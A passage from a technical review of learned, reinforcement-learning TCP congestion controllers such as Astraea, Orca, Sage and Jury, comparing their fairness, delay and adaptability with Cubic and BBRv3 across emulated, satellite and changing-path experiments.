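Liao and colleagues offer an explanation based on plots of the policy's output for a path with a base RTT of 40 ms. The output falls as delay rises, and a flow with low throughput slows down only at a higher delay. Suppose flows at 80 and 20 Mbps share a queue and measure the same delay. That delay can be long enough to shrink the faster flow's window but short enough for the slower flow's window to keep growing, so the rates converge. Aurora's inputs don't distinguish the two flows in this way.

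The explanation depends on the policy keeping this relation between throughput and tolerated delay, and nothing guarantees this outside the training range. The Sussex researchers found that Astraea's fairness fell when both flows had base RTTs above the training limit of 140 ms. It also fell on links outside 40 to 100 Mbps, though Liao and colleagues report training on links up to 160 Mbps. Tian and colleagues also found that Astraea shared bandwidth unfairly on a 350 Mbps link, which is above both upper limits.

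In a test with four flows and a base RTT of 200 ms, the Astraea flows quickly settled at steady but very unequal rates, and the first flow kept taking capacity from those that joined later. A single-flow test would have missed this problem, because Astraea could still use the full capacity of links that were well outside its training range. Training had rewarded both high throughput and equal shares, but only high throughput carried over.

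Orca's fairness depended on buffer size. On the 80 ms path with a 4 BDP buffer, two Orca flows shared evenly and kept delay below Cubic's. With a 1 BDP buffer, their windows oscillated around an unequal split, and with 0.2 BDP they spiked sharply. When the link speed varied instead, Orca was consistently less fair than Cubic with either of the two smaller buffers. It also wasted capacity when buffers were small. In the earlier study, Giacomoni recorded up to about 1,000 times as many retransmissions for Orca as for Cubic.

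Sage's training didn't include base RTTs of 200 ms, yet four Sage flows shared such a path more evenly than Orca flows did, in a pattern much like Cubic's. The policy may have learned something from its recordings of Cubic that also works on longer paths. Sage's training also didn't include buffers as small as 0.2 BDP, and with those its results varied widely between runs, with many retransmissions. Even with a 1 BDP buffer on the 80 ms path, two Sage flows reached equal shares only 110 seconds into the test, which is too late to help a download that lasts a few seconds.

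### Unequal RTTs and several bottlenecks

Flows that share a bottleneck often have different base RTTs because their senders and receivers are in different places. Many rule-based controllers have difficulty with this. Each Vivace trial lasts one RTT, so a flow with a 20 ms RTT can make ten decisions in the time a flow with a 200 ms RTT makes one. In the Sussex tests of Vivace, the flow with the shorter RTT always dominated. With BBRv3 and a buffer of 1 BDP, the flow with the longer RTT took most of the link instead, because its larger BDP estimate led it to keep more packets in flight.

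Astraea did much better than either. The researchers kept one flow's base RTT at 20 ms and raised the other's from 20 to 200 ms. Across this range, the two flows had nearly equal goodput at all three buffer sizes, even when the longer RTT exceeded the 140 ms training limit. Astraea makes decisions at fixed time intervals regardless of RTT, and its reward for equal throughput doesn't depend on RTT either. Liao and colleagues had also trained it on flows with different RTTs, so its training covered most of this test. In their own test with five flows between 40 and 200 ms, the flows with short RTTs still had some advantage.

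Orca was fairer than Cubic with unequal RTTs when the buffer was 0.2 BDP, but persistently unfair with larger buffers. Sage was fairer than Cubic up to about 100 ms and less fair above that.

A flow may also meet congestion at more than one link, and then it is less obvious what a fair division is. Suppose that one long flow crosses three 100 Mbps links, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. One option is to give every flow 50 Mbps. This is max-min fairness, under which no flow can gain except at the expense of a flow that has no more than it does. But each megabit that the long flow gives up makes room for three megabits of other traffic. Proportional fairness takes this into account by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates. If the long flow gets $x$ Mbps, that sum is

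$$\log x + 3\log(100-x),$$

which is highest at $x = 25$. The short flows then get 75 Mbps each, and the total rises from 200 to 250 Mbps.

Cubic was not designed to produce this division, but it comes close because the long flow's packets pass through three buffers and are more likely to meet a full one. Astraea also stayed close to it within its training range. Sage's long flow took more than the short flows on paths of 20 to 60 ms with buffers of 1 or 4 BDP, which is unfair by either definition.

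Liao and colleagues had reported that Astraea's shares were close to max-min fairness with several bottlenecks, but this doesn't contradict the Sussex result. Their layout had one 100 Mbps link and one 20 Mbps link, and only one link limited each flow at a time. Both definitions of fairness give the same division in that case, so the test could not be used to distinguish them.

In their study of satellite networks, *Evaluating Learning Congestion control Schemes for LEO Constellations*, Mazilu, Valentine and Parisis (2025) extended the layout to six bottlenecks. Astraea's long flow got hardly any bandwidth when the base RTT was above 80 ms. They suggest that six queues in a row pushed the total RTT far above any RTT in training. They may be right, but Astraea's training included buffers of up to 16 BDP, which can produce very long RTTs on a single link, so the policy may have more trouble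 with the combination of several queues than with the total delay.

### Sharing a link with Cubic

A new controller has to share links with Cubic while Cubic remains the default on most computers. Orca's results in these tests varied more than any other controller's. On a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 100 ms, its results depended on the buffer size and which flow started first.

| Buffer | Cubic starts first | Orca starts first |
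|---|---|---|
| 0.2 BDP | Orca dominates | Orca dominates |
| 1 BDP | The flows settle at equal shares | Orca dominates |
| 4 BDP | Orca gets almost nothing | Shares repeatedly approach equality and move apart again |

The researchers attribute the effect of starting order to what Orca can measure. A full 4 BDP buffer adds 400 ms to this path's RTT. If Cubic has nearly filled the buffer before Orca starts, the lowest RTT Orca records may be close to 500 ms, and the highest throughput it records is whatever Cubic leaves over. Orca's inputs then look like those from a long, slow path that it is already using fully. If Orca starts first, it measures the real base RTT and the full capacity, and it loses much less throughput to Cubic.

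In shallow buffers, Cubic loses packets often and cuts its window each time, while Orca keeps sending. The researchers also ran one flow of each controller against a growing number of Cubic flows on a 30 ms path with a 0.2 BDP buffer, which holds about 50 packets. Orca's goodput was close to 100 times that of the average Cubic flow. Sage's ranged from about the same as Cubic's to 100 times as high. Astraea's was at least ten times as high as Cubic's, even though its training had included buffers this small. Its training had not included Cubic, since all the flows ran the same policy. A training range defined by link properties leaves out how other senders behave, which seems to have mattered more here than the buffer size.

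With deeper buffers, Astraea lost bandwidth to Cubic instead. Delay rises when Cubic fills the buffer, and Astraea slows down because its training penalised delay. With a 4 BDP buffer and a base RTT above 60 ms, Cubic took the whole link. Sage also gave up nearly all its bandwidth with buffers of 1 and 4 BDP, though both controllers still count as friendly.

Rule-based controllers did not always share bandwidth fairly either. BBRv3 dominated a single Cubic flow in small and medium buffers, and against several Cubic flows it took two to three times the average Cubic flow's goodput. Vivace usually got less bandwidth than its competitors. The learned controllers are unusual in how widely their share swings, particularly Orca's, and in how hard those swings are to predict from the design.

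In Liao and colleagues' tests, both Aurora and BBR got roughly 10 to 60 times Cubic's throughput, even though Aurora's inputs might suggest that it would slow down when Cubic builds a queue. Liao and colleagues also ran several Aurora flows on an 80 Mbps link with a buffer of 8 BDP, and one flow took all the bandwidth. They were promoting a competing design, but Aurora was also unfair in the earlier Sussex study.

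These tests also show that a correct result can mislead when it covers only a narrow range of conditions. Yen and colleagues had shown Sage sharing fairly with one Cubic flow in one setting. The Sussex researchers reproduced that result but found that Sage took less than its fair share in most other settings. Liao and colleagues had tested Astraea's friendliness with a 1 BDP buffer. The Sussex results agree with theirs at that size, but with a 0.2 BDP buffer on the same 30 ms path, Astraea left Cubic with little bandwidth.

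### How the router can hide unfairness

The Sussex results for Astraea conflict with its designers' in one important test. Liao and colleagues started several Astraea flows one after another and reported that they quickly reached equal shares, with an average Jain's index of 0.991. In a similar test at Sussex, the flows also settled quickly, but not always at equal shares. The Sussex researchers suspect that the emulated router in the original tests was enforcing fairness. They found fair queueing in the designers' published configuration files but could not be certain that it explained the difference.

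In an ordinary router, all packets wait in one queue and leave in order of arrival, so a flow with more packets in the queue gets more of the link. With fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and takes packets from them in turn. Suppose two flows share a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 20 ms and a deep buffer. One keeps 300 packets in flight and the other 100.

| | Goodput of the two flows | Goodput ratio | RTT of the two flows |
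|---|---|---|---|
| Single queue | 75 and 25 Mbps | 0.33 | 48 and 48 ms |
| Fair queueing | 50 and 50 Mbps | 1.00 | 72 and 24 ms |

The controllers send exactly as before, but the goodput ratio is now perfect, and the aggressive flow delays only its own packets. A fairness test on this link therefore mostly measures the router's behavior rather than the controller's.

Mazilu, Valentine and Parisis repeated their unequal-RTT tests with stochastic fair queueing, a version of fair queueing that assigns flows to a fixed set of queues by hashing their addresses. Vivace had been the least fair controller with a single queue, but with fair queueing its flows got nearly equal shares. BBRv3 also became much fairer. Sage remained less fair when the RTTs were far apart. This may be because a router can hold back a flow that sends too much but can't speed up one that sends too little.

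Fair queueing is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results on Astraea, but it can't have been active in all the original tests. In the same paper, Aurora took a whole link from its competitors and BBR got many times Cubic's throughput, and fair queueing would have prevented both.

Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of measure. Liao and colleagues tested Astraea with two to eight flows at 20 to 200 Mbps and 30 to 200 ms, partly outside its training range, and reported a Jain's index above 0.95 everywhere. An index of about 0.95 is still compatible with uneven shares, such as when one of four flows on a 100 Mbps link gets 35 Mbps and the others get 21.7 Mbps each. But the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the very unequal shares that the Sussex researchers found at 200 ms. Repeating the designers' tests with a single queue is the obvious way to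 settle the matter.

### Paths that change during a flow

The learned controllers failed most clearly in a test without competing traffic. The Sussex researchers ran a single flow for 300 seconds and, every ten seconds, randomly reset the path's link speed to between 1 and 100 Mbps and its base RTT to between 20 and 200 ms. They repeated this 50 times and gave every controller the same sequences of changes.

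Cubic followed the available capacity best, with BBRv3 slightly behind because it can wait up to three seconds before testing for new capacity. Vivace was much slower, since its trials take longer on long paths. All three reinforcement-learning controllers did badly. Astraea got less than half the best possible goodput. Orca's sending rate collapsed in one run when the base RTT jumped, and it did not respond when capacity increased ten seconds later. Sage had the lowest average goodput of all, although some of its training recordings included changes in link speed, which always multiplied the speed by one of a few fixed factors.

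The researchers attribute Orca's and Astraea's poor results to comparing the current RTT with the lowest RTT so far, which makes a longer path look like a queue. But the test also put the controllers outside their training ranges in several other ways. The buffer was always 638 kB, which is 255 BDP on a 1 Mbps link with a 20 ms base RTT and takes five seconds to empty. On a 100 Mbps link with a 200 ms base RTT, it is only 0.26 BDP. Many of the link speeds were also far below Astraea's trained minimum. A poor result could come from any of these conditions or from the changes themselves.

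The satellite study separates these explanations better. Mazilu, Valentine and Parisis changed the path every 15 seconds, but kept the link speed between 50 and 100 Mbps and the base RTT between 10 and 100 ms. They set the buffer to the average BDP, about 516 kB, which is between 0.4 and 8 BDP depending on the path. All these values are within Astraea's training range. Apart from the path changes, the only difference is that Astraea trained with two to five flows, though some of them probably had the link to themselves for a while because their start times were random. Astraea still got less than half the optimum. It filled the link while the base RTT was at its lowest, but left much of the capacity unused when the RTT rose.

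Another of their experiments points to the same cause. Two pairs of flows began on separate links, moved onto one shared link after 100 seconds and separated again after 200. The two pairs still had different base RTTs while they shared the link, so the main change was in competition and available capacity. After they separated, each pair had a whole link to itself. Over the next 100 RTTs, Astraea took up the free capacity faster than any other controller, and Sage did about as well as the rule-based ones. Cubic was slow because the flat part of its growth curve was still near a window size set while the pairs were competing. Astraea can therefore react quickly to some changes that Cubic handles badly, but it has difficulty with a rising base RTT, which its training never included.

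### Satellite paths

Such changes occur in practice on low Earth orbit (LEO) satellite networks, because the satellites move at around 7.5 km per second and a ground terminal must keep switching between them. Each switch, or handover, can lose packets and change the base RTT. In *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*, a follow-up to the first satellite study, Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues emulated six paths between cities. On some, packets travel between satellites over laser links, while on others, called bent-pipe paths, each satellite relays packets back down to a ground station.

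| Path | Cubic | BBRv3 | Vivace | Astraea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle to New York, laser links | 93.2 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 53.7 |
| Seattle to New York, bent pipe | 49.0 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 65.7 |
| San Diego to New York, laser links | 91.3 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 58.5 |
| San Diego to New York, bent pipe | 43.7 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 48.0 |
| New York to London, laser links | 76.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 | 43.7 |
| San Diego to Shanghai, laser links | 95.2 | 92.3 | 87.1 | 79.4 |

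A single BBRv3 flow averaged a goodput of about 90 per cent of capacity on every path, while a single Astraea flow averaged between 44 and 79 per cent. Astraea did best between San Diego and Shanghai, where the base RTT changed least. Neither Astraea nor Cubic suits the two bent-pipe paths, but Astraea beat Cubic on both. Frequent handovers there made Cubic lose so many packets that its window had no time to recover.

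Astraea's own measurements showed little sign of a problem, and judged only by delay and loss, it seemed to be performing better than Cubic. Its average RTT was at most 6 per cent above the base RTT, and its retransmission rate was the lowest or nearly the lowest on every path. Cubic's average RTT reached 2.14 times the base value on the first path, where it used 93 per cent of the capacity.

LeoCC, a rule-based controller derived from the first version of BBR, did much better on these paths. A companion program notifies the sender when the satellite path has changed, and the sender then discards its old estimates and measures again. LeoCC used at least 93.5 per cent of capacity on all six paths, but on most of them it had more retransmissions than any other controller. Its results suggest that the paths are difficult mainly for controllers that keep using old measurements. BBRv3 has a milder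 form of the same problem, and took about 12 seconds to recover after one large increase in base RTT.

The first satellite study also included Sage, which left so much capacity unused that Mazilu, Valentine and Parisis could not judge its fairness on these paths. If two flows together fill only half a link, neither has to slow down to make room for the other, so equal shares are little evidence of fairness.

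### Random loss and queueing delay

The learned controllers handled random loss well. In another version of the Sussex test with a changing path, the researchers fixed the base RTT at 100 ms and varied the link speed and the random loss rate (0 to 5 per cent). Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than they had with a changing base RTT. Cubic's sending rate fell sharply, and BBRv3's collapsed when losses exceeded its 2 per cent limit.

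This is an advantage on a noisy radio link, but it doesn't make the learned controllers the best choice there. Vivace still did better than all three in this test, although it lost more performance than its designers' results had suggested, since they had tried random loss only up to 1 per cent. Tolerating loss keeps a controller from slowing down unnecessarily, but doesn't help it find new capacity when the link speeds up.

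The satellite tests used lower loss rates, from 0 to 1 per cent, and BBRv3's results differed between the two studies. It followed the available bandwidth well in the first study, but performed poorly when loss was high in the follow-up, which also interrupted the link briefly every 15 seconds. Astraea's results barely changed with loss in either study, but they were poor even without loss.

Learned controllers also kept queues short in some of the tests with several flows. With four flows and buffers of 1 or 4 BDP, Sage added the least delay of any controller, and Astraea added much less than Cubic or BBRv3. Orca added the most of the three reinforcement-learning controllers, although its reward also penalises delay. In the follow-up satellite study, Mazilu and colleagues ran up to 20 flows at once on a 50 ms path with a 5 BDP buffer. Astraea had the smallest standing queue, although it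 had been trained with at most five flows. Its queue grew with the number of flows because Astraea targets a small delay for each flow, and these delays add up.

### What emulation can establish

All these results come from emulated networks, and the emulator itself affects them. Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulation vs Simulation* that an emulator's packets move in real time, so the load on the host computer affects exactly when each one leaves. Two runs with identical settings therefore produce different RTT measurements, so they repeat each test and report averages. Nobody outside the satellite operators can check an emulation of their networks in detail, because the operators don't publish how they route traffic or handle handovers.

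Simulation avoids the timing noise but can make a learned controller look better than it is. The simulator's clock stops while the policy computes its next action, so even a very slow neural network responds instantly in simulated time. On a real computer, traffic conditions have changed slightly by the time the action takes effect.

Valentine and colleagues compared the two methods by training a new version of Orca for simulation and testing it against the original in emulation. The simulated version was much fairer to other Orca flows, with both equal and unequal RTTs, but just as slow to respond when the path changed. The researchers also had to use a different training algorithm for the new version, which they think probably explains at least some of the difference in fairness. The slow response persisted after retraining and in a new test environment, which makes it more likely that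 the cause is in Orca's inputs and reward, as Valentine and colleagues believe. Orca's fairness, which isn't part of its reward, is much less certain to persist after retraining.

The main weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from one laboratory. The Sussex studies share authors and methods, so an error in the test network could affect several of them. In the satellite tests, the researchers ran Sage in a virtual machine because it did not work with their version of Linux, and this may have put it at some disadvantage. They have published their code and data, so others can check the results.

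The tests also cover only four controllers: Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea. The Sussex researchers list 13 reinforcement-learning designs with a working sender, but only six have public code. Jury, which its designers built specifically to keep flows fair outside the training range, is not one of the six.

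## Experiments on what the controller is allowed to see

The Sussex tests show when learned controllers fail but can't establish why. To find out why, researchers need to change one thing about a controller, such as its inputs, then retrain it and test it again. Such experiments are rare. The evidence for two common explanations, an out-of-date minimum RTT and slow decisions, is mainly that the proposed mechanisms fit the measurements. Researchers have tested a third explanation, the use of throughput as an input, by retraining Astraea without that input.

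### An out-of-date minimum RTT

Suppose an Astraea flow has a 100 Mbps path to itself with a base RTT of 20 ms, and keeps about one BDP, or 167 packets, in flight. Then the route changes, and the base RTT jumps to 200 ms with no queue anywhere. Acknowledgements now take ten times as long to arrive, so throughput drops to 10 Mbps, and the sender should enlarge its window tenfold. But the lowest recorded delay is still 20 ms, so the delay ratio rises from 1 to 10. In training, a ratio of 10 always meant a long queue, so the policy slows the flow down.

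The same inputs could also come from a very different situation, in which the path stays at 20 ms but other flows arrive and fill a deep buffer until 1,667 packets are in flight. The RTT is again 200 ms, and a flow with 167 of those packets gets a tenth of the link.

| | Longer path, no queue | Same path, long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput divided by the highest so far | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delay divided by the lowest so far | 10 | 10 |
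| Window divided by (highest throughput × lowest delay) | 1 | 1 |
| Packet loss | 0 | 0 |
| What the sender should do | Enlarge the window tenfold | Help the queue drain |

No policy could choose correctly in both cases from these values alone. A history of them could help, because sending less reduces queueing delay but not the base RTT. Astraea's policy does receive values from several past intervals, but the base RTT never changed during a flow in training, so training didn't require the policy to distinguish a longer path from a longer queue.

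Mazilu and colleagues attribute the failure to the out-of-date minimum, but not on the basis of an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They did not retrain Astraea with a minimum that expires or with base RTTs that change.

The timing in Mazilu and colleagues' later satellite study fits the diagnosis well. In one run, Astraea began to leave capacity unused at 135 seconds, when the base RTT rose above its recorded minimum. It did not do badly when the RTT fell to a new low, as it should have if any change of path were enough to disrupt the policy.

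Mazilu and colleagues also blame the reward functions of Orca, Sage and Astraea for relying on estimates that can go out of date. This explanation is less convincing for Astraea, because Liao and colleagues calculated its delay penalty from the emulated link's true base delay, and the policy doesn't use the reward after training. The problem is more likely the inputs and the lack of changing paths during training.

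Letting the minimum expire can cause the opposite error. *MVFST-RL* (2019), a framework for training congestion controllers, estimates queueing delay by subtracting the minimum RTT from a recent RTT. The paper notes that this estimate can be far too low during ongoing congestion, so the controller still gets a high reward. This would happen if the minimum included queueing delay. Suppose a path has a base RTT of 20 ms, and the RTT stays between 110 and 120 ms until all older readings have expired. The minimum is then 110 ms, so the estimated queueing delay is at most 10 ms when the true figure is up to 100 ms. BBR guards against this by regularly cutting its data in flight so that the queue can drain. A learned controller with an expiring minimum would probably need a similar routine.

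### Waiting for acknowledgements

A controller's inputs can also be accurate but arrive too late. Aurora calculates its inputs over a monitor interval, which must be long enough to collect perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Genet*). When the link slows down, Aurora needs to react quickly, but acknowledgements arrive further apart, so the interval gets longer and Aurora makes decisions less often.

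On a 30 Mbps link, 50 acknowledgements arrive in 20 ms. If the link drops to 3 Mbps, they take 200 ms. Aurora keeps sending at 30 Mbps until that 200 ms interval ends, so 500 packets enter the buffer and only 50 leave. If the buffer can hold the other 450, they add 1.8 seconds of delay. Aurora then lowers its rate by at most 2.5 per cent per decision, so it needs about 93 decisions to reach 3 Mbps.

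Cubic and BBR can adjust how they send with every acknowledgement. Cubic's window also limits its sending rate without any decision by the algorithm, because a sender with a full window can transmit a new packet only when an acknowledgement arrives. When the link slows down, Cubic's sending rate therefore falls with it within about one round trip.

Xia and colleagues use this difference to explain why more training can't always bring Aurora up to the level of a rule-based controller. They argue from Aurora's design and don't report results for a version with shorter intervals, but some results in the Jury paper are consistent with their explanation. Tian and colleagues retrained Aurora on links of 20 to 100 Mbps and found that it used steady links at lower speeds acceptably but struggled on a recorded mobile link whose speed kept changing. They attribute this to link speeds of around 5 Mbps,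 below the training range. Yet the steady tests started at 10 Mbps, which was also below the range, so the changes in speed may have mattered more than the low speed.

Making decisions at fixed time intervals avoids this delay, but leaves the controller with few packets to measure on a slow link. At 5 Mbps, a 30 ms interval carries only about 12 packets. Tian and colleagues gave Jury a hand-written rule that raises its rate as fast as possible whenever an interval contains too few packets. The rule also serves as a start-up phase. If a link is too slow to carry the required number of packets per interval, Jury could keep speeding up after the link is full.

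Small windows can also make actions too coarse. Liao and colleagues found that Astraea was less fair at 20 Mbps with a 30 ms RTT than at 50 Mbps, and suggested rounding as the cause. The BDP at 20 Mbps is 50 packets, so five flows would have about 10 each. A 2.5 per cent increase in one flow's window would be a quarter of a packet, but the window can only be a whole number of packets.

### Why Astraea needs throughput

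Astraea's problem on fast links led to the most informative experiment on inputs. When Tian and colleagues ran three Astraea flows with a 30 ms RTT, the flows shared a 100 Mbps link evenly but a 350 Mbps link unevenly. They argue that on a fast link one of Astraea's inputs, the flow's highest throughput so far, falls outside the range seen in training, which makes the policy's output unpredictable.

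An equal share for each of three flows is 33 Mbps on the slower link and 117 Mbps on the faster one. Liao and colleagues report that Astraea's training included two to five flows on links of 40 to 160 Mbps, so equal shares in training ranged from 8 to 80 Mbps, below the faster link's 117 Mbps. They still found high fairness on a 600 Mbps link, perhaps because they ran 10 to 50 flows there, which kept equal shares between 12 and 60 Mbps, within the training range. The speed of each flow may therefore matter more than the speed of the link, although fair queueing could also have helped in their test.

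Tian and colleagues then retrained Astraea without two of its inputs, the highest throughput and the ratio of current to highest throughput, hoping that the new policy would work at more link speeds. The new policy could hardly learn to converge even in its training conditions.

The same explanation applies to Aurora. Flows that share a queue have about the same delay and loss, so a policy that receives only those measurements has no basis for slowing the faster flow more than the slower one.

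Astraea needs throughput to share a link fairly, but throughput alone doesn't show whether a flow has its fair share. A flow at 40 Mbps has more than its share if two flows use a 60 Mbps link, and far less if three use a 350 Mbps link. To tell these cases apart, the sender would need to know the link's capacity, which it can't measure directly while other flows are using part of it.

The experiment shows that Astraea needs some information about throughput to converge, but not that the raw throughput input caused the unfairness at 350 Mbps. The retrained policy didn't work well enough to test this on a faster link. Removing only the highest throughput from the inputs and keeping the ratio would have been a cleaner test, but Tian and colleagues don't report one.

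### Jury's inputs

Jury addresses the dilemma by handling fairness outside the neural network, which receives only changes in delay and loss. A fixed formula then adjusts the neural network's output according to the flow's share of the link.

The delay input is the difference between the average RTTs of two successive intervals. While a queue is growing, this is

$$\Delta RTT = \Delta t\,\frac{X-c}{c},$$

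where $\Delta t$ is the length of the interval, $X$ the combined sending rate of all flows and $c$ the link's capacity. With 30 ms intervals, sending 10 per cent too much raises the RTT by 3 ms per interval, whether the link runs at 20 Mbps or 10 Gbps. The loss input compares the fraction of packets that arrived with the fraction in the previous interval, so a steady rate of random loss cancels out. Flows at the same bottleneck should therefore receive nearly the same inputs, even if their throughputs and base RTTs differ.

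These inputs should also make Jury less vulnerable to an out-of-date minimum RTT. If the base RTT jumps from 20 to 200 ms, the change appears as one very large increase, which Jury clips to a preset limit, and then the difference returns to zero. Jury's published tests don't include such a jump, so this is a prediction from the design.

However, a steady queue also disappears from the inputs. If a queue adds a constant 50 ms, the difference in RTT is zero, as on an idle link. The neural network can detect the queue only when its length changes, for example when the flow slows down and the RTT falls. Jury makes such changes more likely by usually replacing an output near zero with a full step up or down. Both directions are equally likely, so the average output stays the same.

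### Estimating a flow's share

Jury estimates each flow's share from what happens when the flow changes its sending rate. Suppose that several flows fill a link of capacity $c$. One flow sends at rate $x$, and all the flows together send at rate $X$. With a single queue, each flow gets throughput in proportion to its sending rate:

$$y = \frac{x}{X}\,c.$$

The flow then multiplies its sending rate by $m$ while the others keep theirs constant. Its new throughput is

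$$y' = \frac{mx}{X+(m-1)x}\,c.$$

Let $s = x/X = y/c$ be the flow's original share, and let $g = y'/y$ be the factor by which its throughput grows. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$g = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)s},$$

and solving for the share gives

$$s = \frac{m-g}{g\,(m-1)}.$$

The sender has $m$ and can measure $g$, so it doesn't need the capacity or the number of flows. If a flow has 50 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link and sends 10 per cent more, its throughput rises to 55/105 of the link, or 52.4 Mbps. That makes $g$ about 1.048, and the formula gives a share of 0.5.

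| Link speed | Throughput before | Throughput after sending 10% more | $g$ | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 10 Mbps | 10.9 Mbps | 1.089 | 0.1 |
| 100 Mbps | 50 Mbps | 52.4 Mbps | 1.048 | 0.5 |
| 100 Mbps | 90 Mbps | 90.8 Mbps | 1.009 | 0.9 |
| 350 Mbps | 175 Mbps | 183.3 Mbps | 1.048 | 0.5 |

A small flow gains almost the full 10 per cent because most of the packets it displaces belong to other flows, while a large flow gains less because it mostly displaces its own packets.

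The neural network's output is a range of actions, with midpoint $\mu$ and radius $\delta$. The formula picks one action from the range:

$$a = \mu + (1-2s)\,\delta.$$

Jury then changes the window by up to 2.5 per cent, using the same rule as Aurora and Astraea. If $\mu$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.5, a flow with 80 per cent of the link gets an action of −0.3 and a flow with 20 per cent gets +0.3. On a 100 Mbps link, one decision changes their rates from 80 and 20 Mbps to about 79.4 and 20.2 Mbps. If $\mu$ and $\delta$ stayed the same, the ratio between their rates would fall from 4 to 1.2 in about five seconds.

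The neural network still has to find the right total rate. Ten equal flows each have a share of 0.1 and get an action of $\mu + 0.8\delta$, so they hold steady only if $\mu$ is $-0.8\delta$. The neural network isn't given the number of flows, so it has to reach this value by responding to rising delay. The formula ensures only that, within any given range, larger flows get lower actions.

### When the estimate is wrong

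The derivation assumes a full link. If the link has spare capacity instead, sending 10 per cent more yields 10 per cent more throughput, so $g$ equals $m$ and the estimated share is 0. The flow then gets the highest action in its range, which is reasonable because capacity is going unused.

Other flows are a bigger problem for this estimate. If two equal flows both speed up by 10 per cent on a full link, neither gains any throughput, and each estimates its share as 1. Under fair queueing, a flow that has reached the router's limit also gains no throughput by sending more, so its estimate is 1 whatever its true share. The router still enforces fairness, but the neural network would have to compensate for the low actions to keep the link full.

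Small errors in measured throughput cause large errors in a flow's estimated share of the link. When a flow with half the link sends 2.5 per cent more, its throughput should rise by 1.2 per cent. If the measured throughput is 1 per cent too high, the estimated share drops from 0.5 to about 0.1, and if it is 1 per cent too low, the estimate rises to about 0.9. Tian and colleagues therefore average the signals over time and clip extreme values. They found that noise didn't seriously harm performance, perhaps because each decision changes the rate only slightly and errors average out.

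### Jury against retrained controllers

Tian and colleagues retrained Astraea, Orca and Aurora on the same networks as Jury to compare the designs under equal conditions. These networks had link speeds of 20 to 100 Mbps, base RTTs of 10 to 60 ms, buffers of 0.8 to 1.5 BDP and up to 0.1 per cent random loss. Training also included 2 to 10 competing flows, some running the same controller and some Cubic.

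This rules out differences in training range as an explanation for the results, which the Sussex tests of published models could not do. But it also means Astraea was trained without some of the conditions its designers had included, including longer base RTTs and much deeper buffers. The comparison shows how well each design copes with narrow training, but it is weaker evidence of which published controller works best.

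Tian and colleagues ran the main fairness test 60 times, on links of 20 to 400 Mbps with one-way delays of 10 to 75 ms and up to 0.3 per cent random loss. In each run, three flows with the same controller started 60 seconds apart and ran for 180 seconds each. Jury had the highest average Jain's index, at 0.94, and its 5th percentile was 0.82. For three flows on a 100 Mbps link, an index of 0.94 corresponds to a split of, for example, 44, 33 and 23 Mbps, and 0.82 to about 53, 33 and 14 Mbps.

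Jury also did well in several more specific tests:

- Twenty flows shared a link, half with a base RTT of 30 ms and half with 90 ms. They averaged 10.3 and 11.1 Mbps respectively, although training had included at most 10 competing flows.
- A single flow on an emulated satellite link with an 800 ms RTT and 0.74 per cent random loss used more than 75 per cent of the capacity and added about 18 ms of delay. Unlike the paths in the Sussex satellite studies, this one had a fixed base RTT.
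- On a 10 Gbps connection, 100 times the highest speed in training, Jury used about as much capacity as BBR with less delay.

Jury has no comparable guarantee when it competes with Cubic. The formula makes flows converge only if they all use Jury, and Tian and colleagues say that Jury's learned behaviour towards Cubic may not carry over to other networks.

Turning inputs into ratios isn't enough to prevent failures outside the training range. Orca and Aurora both do this, yet Orca's link use fell below 20 per cent when the base delay exceeded its training range, and Aurora left capacity unused above 300 Mbps. Tian and colleagues suggest that the network's response to actions also differs outside the training range. With 30 ms intervals, the effect of an action shows up after two intervals when the RTT is 60 ms, but after eight when it is 240 ms. A policy trained on short RTTs may therefore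 keep acting before the effects of its earlier actions appear in its measurements.

Jury deals with this by tracking the packets sent in each interval and matching their acknowledgements to the action that preceded them. It is hard to attribute Jury's success to its restricted inputs alone, because its measurement timing, reward and formula also differ from Astraea's. Tian and colleagues ran Jury with and without the formula to measure processor load, which barely changed, but they report fairness only for the complete design. Other researchers have yet to report fairness with parts of the design removed. The Jury paper gives an address for the code, but Mazilu and colleagues list the code as unavailable.

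### Why Orca looks fairer here

Orca's average Jain's index in the main fairness test was 0.91, close to Jury's 0.94, but in the Sussex tests it shared links unfairly in many settings. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the different measures used. In the Sussex tests with two flows and a 1 BDP buffer, Orca's goodput ratio was consistently below 0.5, meaning one flow got more than twice as much as the other. For two flows, a ratio of 0.5 gives a Jain's index of 0.9. For three flows, an index of 0.91 could mean a split such as 46, 33 and 21 Mbps, where the ratio of the smallest to the largest is 0.46.

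Orca's 0.91 is a mean over many networks, which can hide greater unfairness on some of them. Tian and colleagues found that Orca shared unevenly and used less of the link at 350 Mbps with a 150 ms RTT and 0.2 per cent loss. Because start times were staggered, only one flow was active for 120 of the 300 seconds in each run. Tian and colleagues don't say whether they counted those periods. If they did, and scored them as perfectly fair, Orca's average while flows were competing would be about 0.85. The Sussex researchers compared flows only near the end of each test, when both were active.

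Retraining may also have made a difference. The retrained Orca was trained with competing Orca and Cubic flows in conditions that Tian and colleagues chose, whereas the Sussex researchers used the published model. Orca also became fairer when Valentine and colleagues retrained it, though with a different training algorithm.

Buffer size is another possible cause, since it affected Orca's fairness in the Sussex tests. Tian and colleagues trained Orca with buffers close to 1 BDP, but don't give the buffer size for the main fairness test. The two studies also tested different delays. Some of the most extreme unfairness in the Sussex tests occurred with four flows and a base RTT of 200 ms, when some Orca flows got almost no bandwidth. The longest base RTT in the Jury fairness test was 150 ms, so its average includes no comparable case.

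## Searching for the worst case

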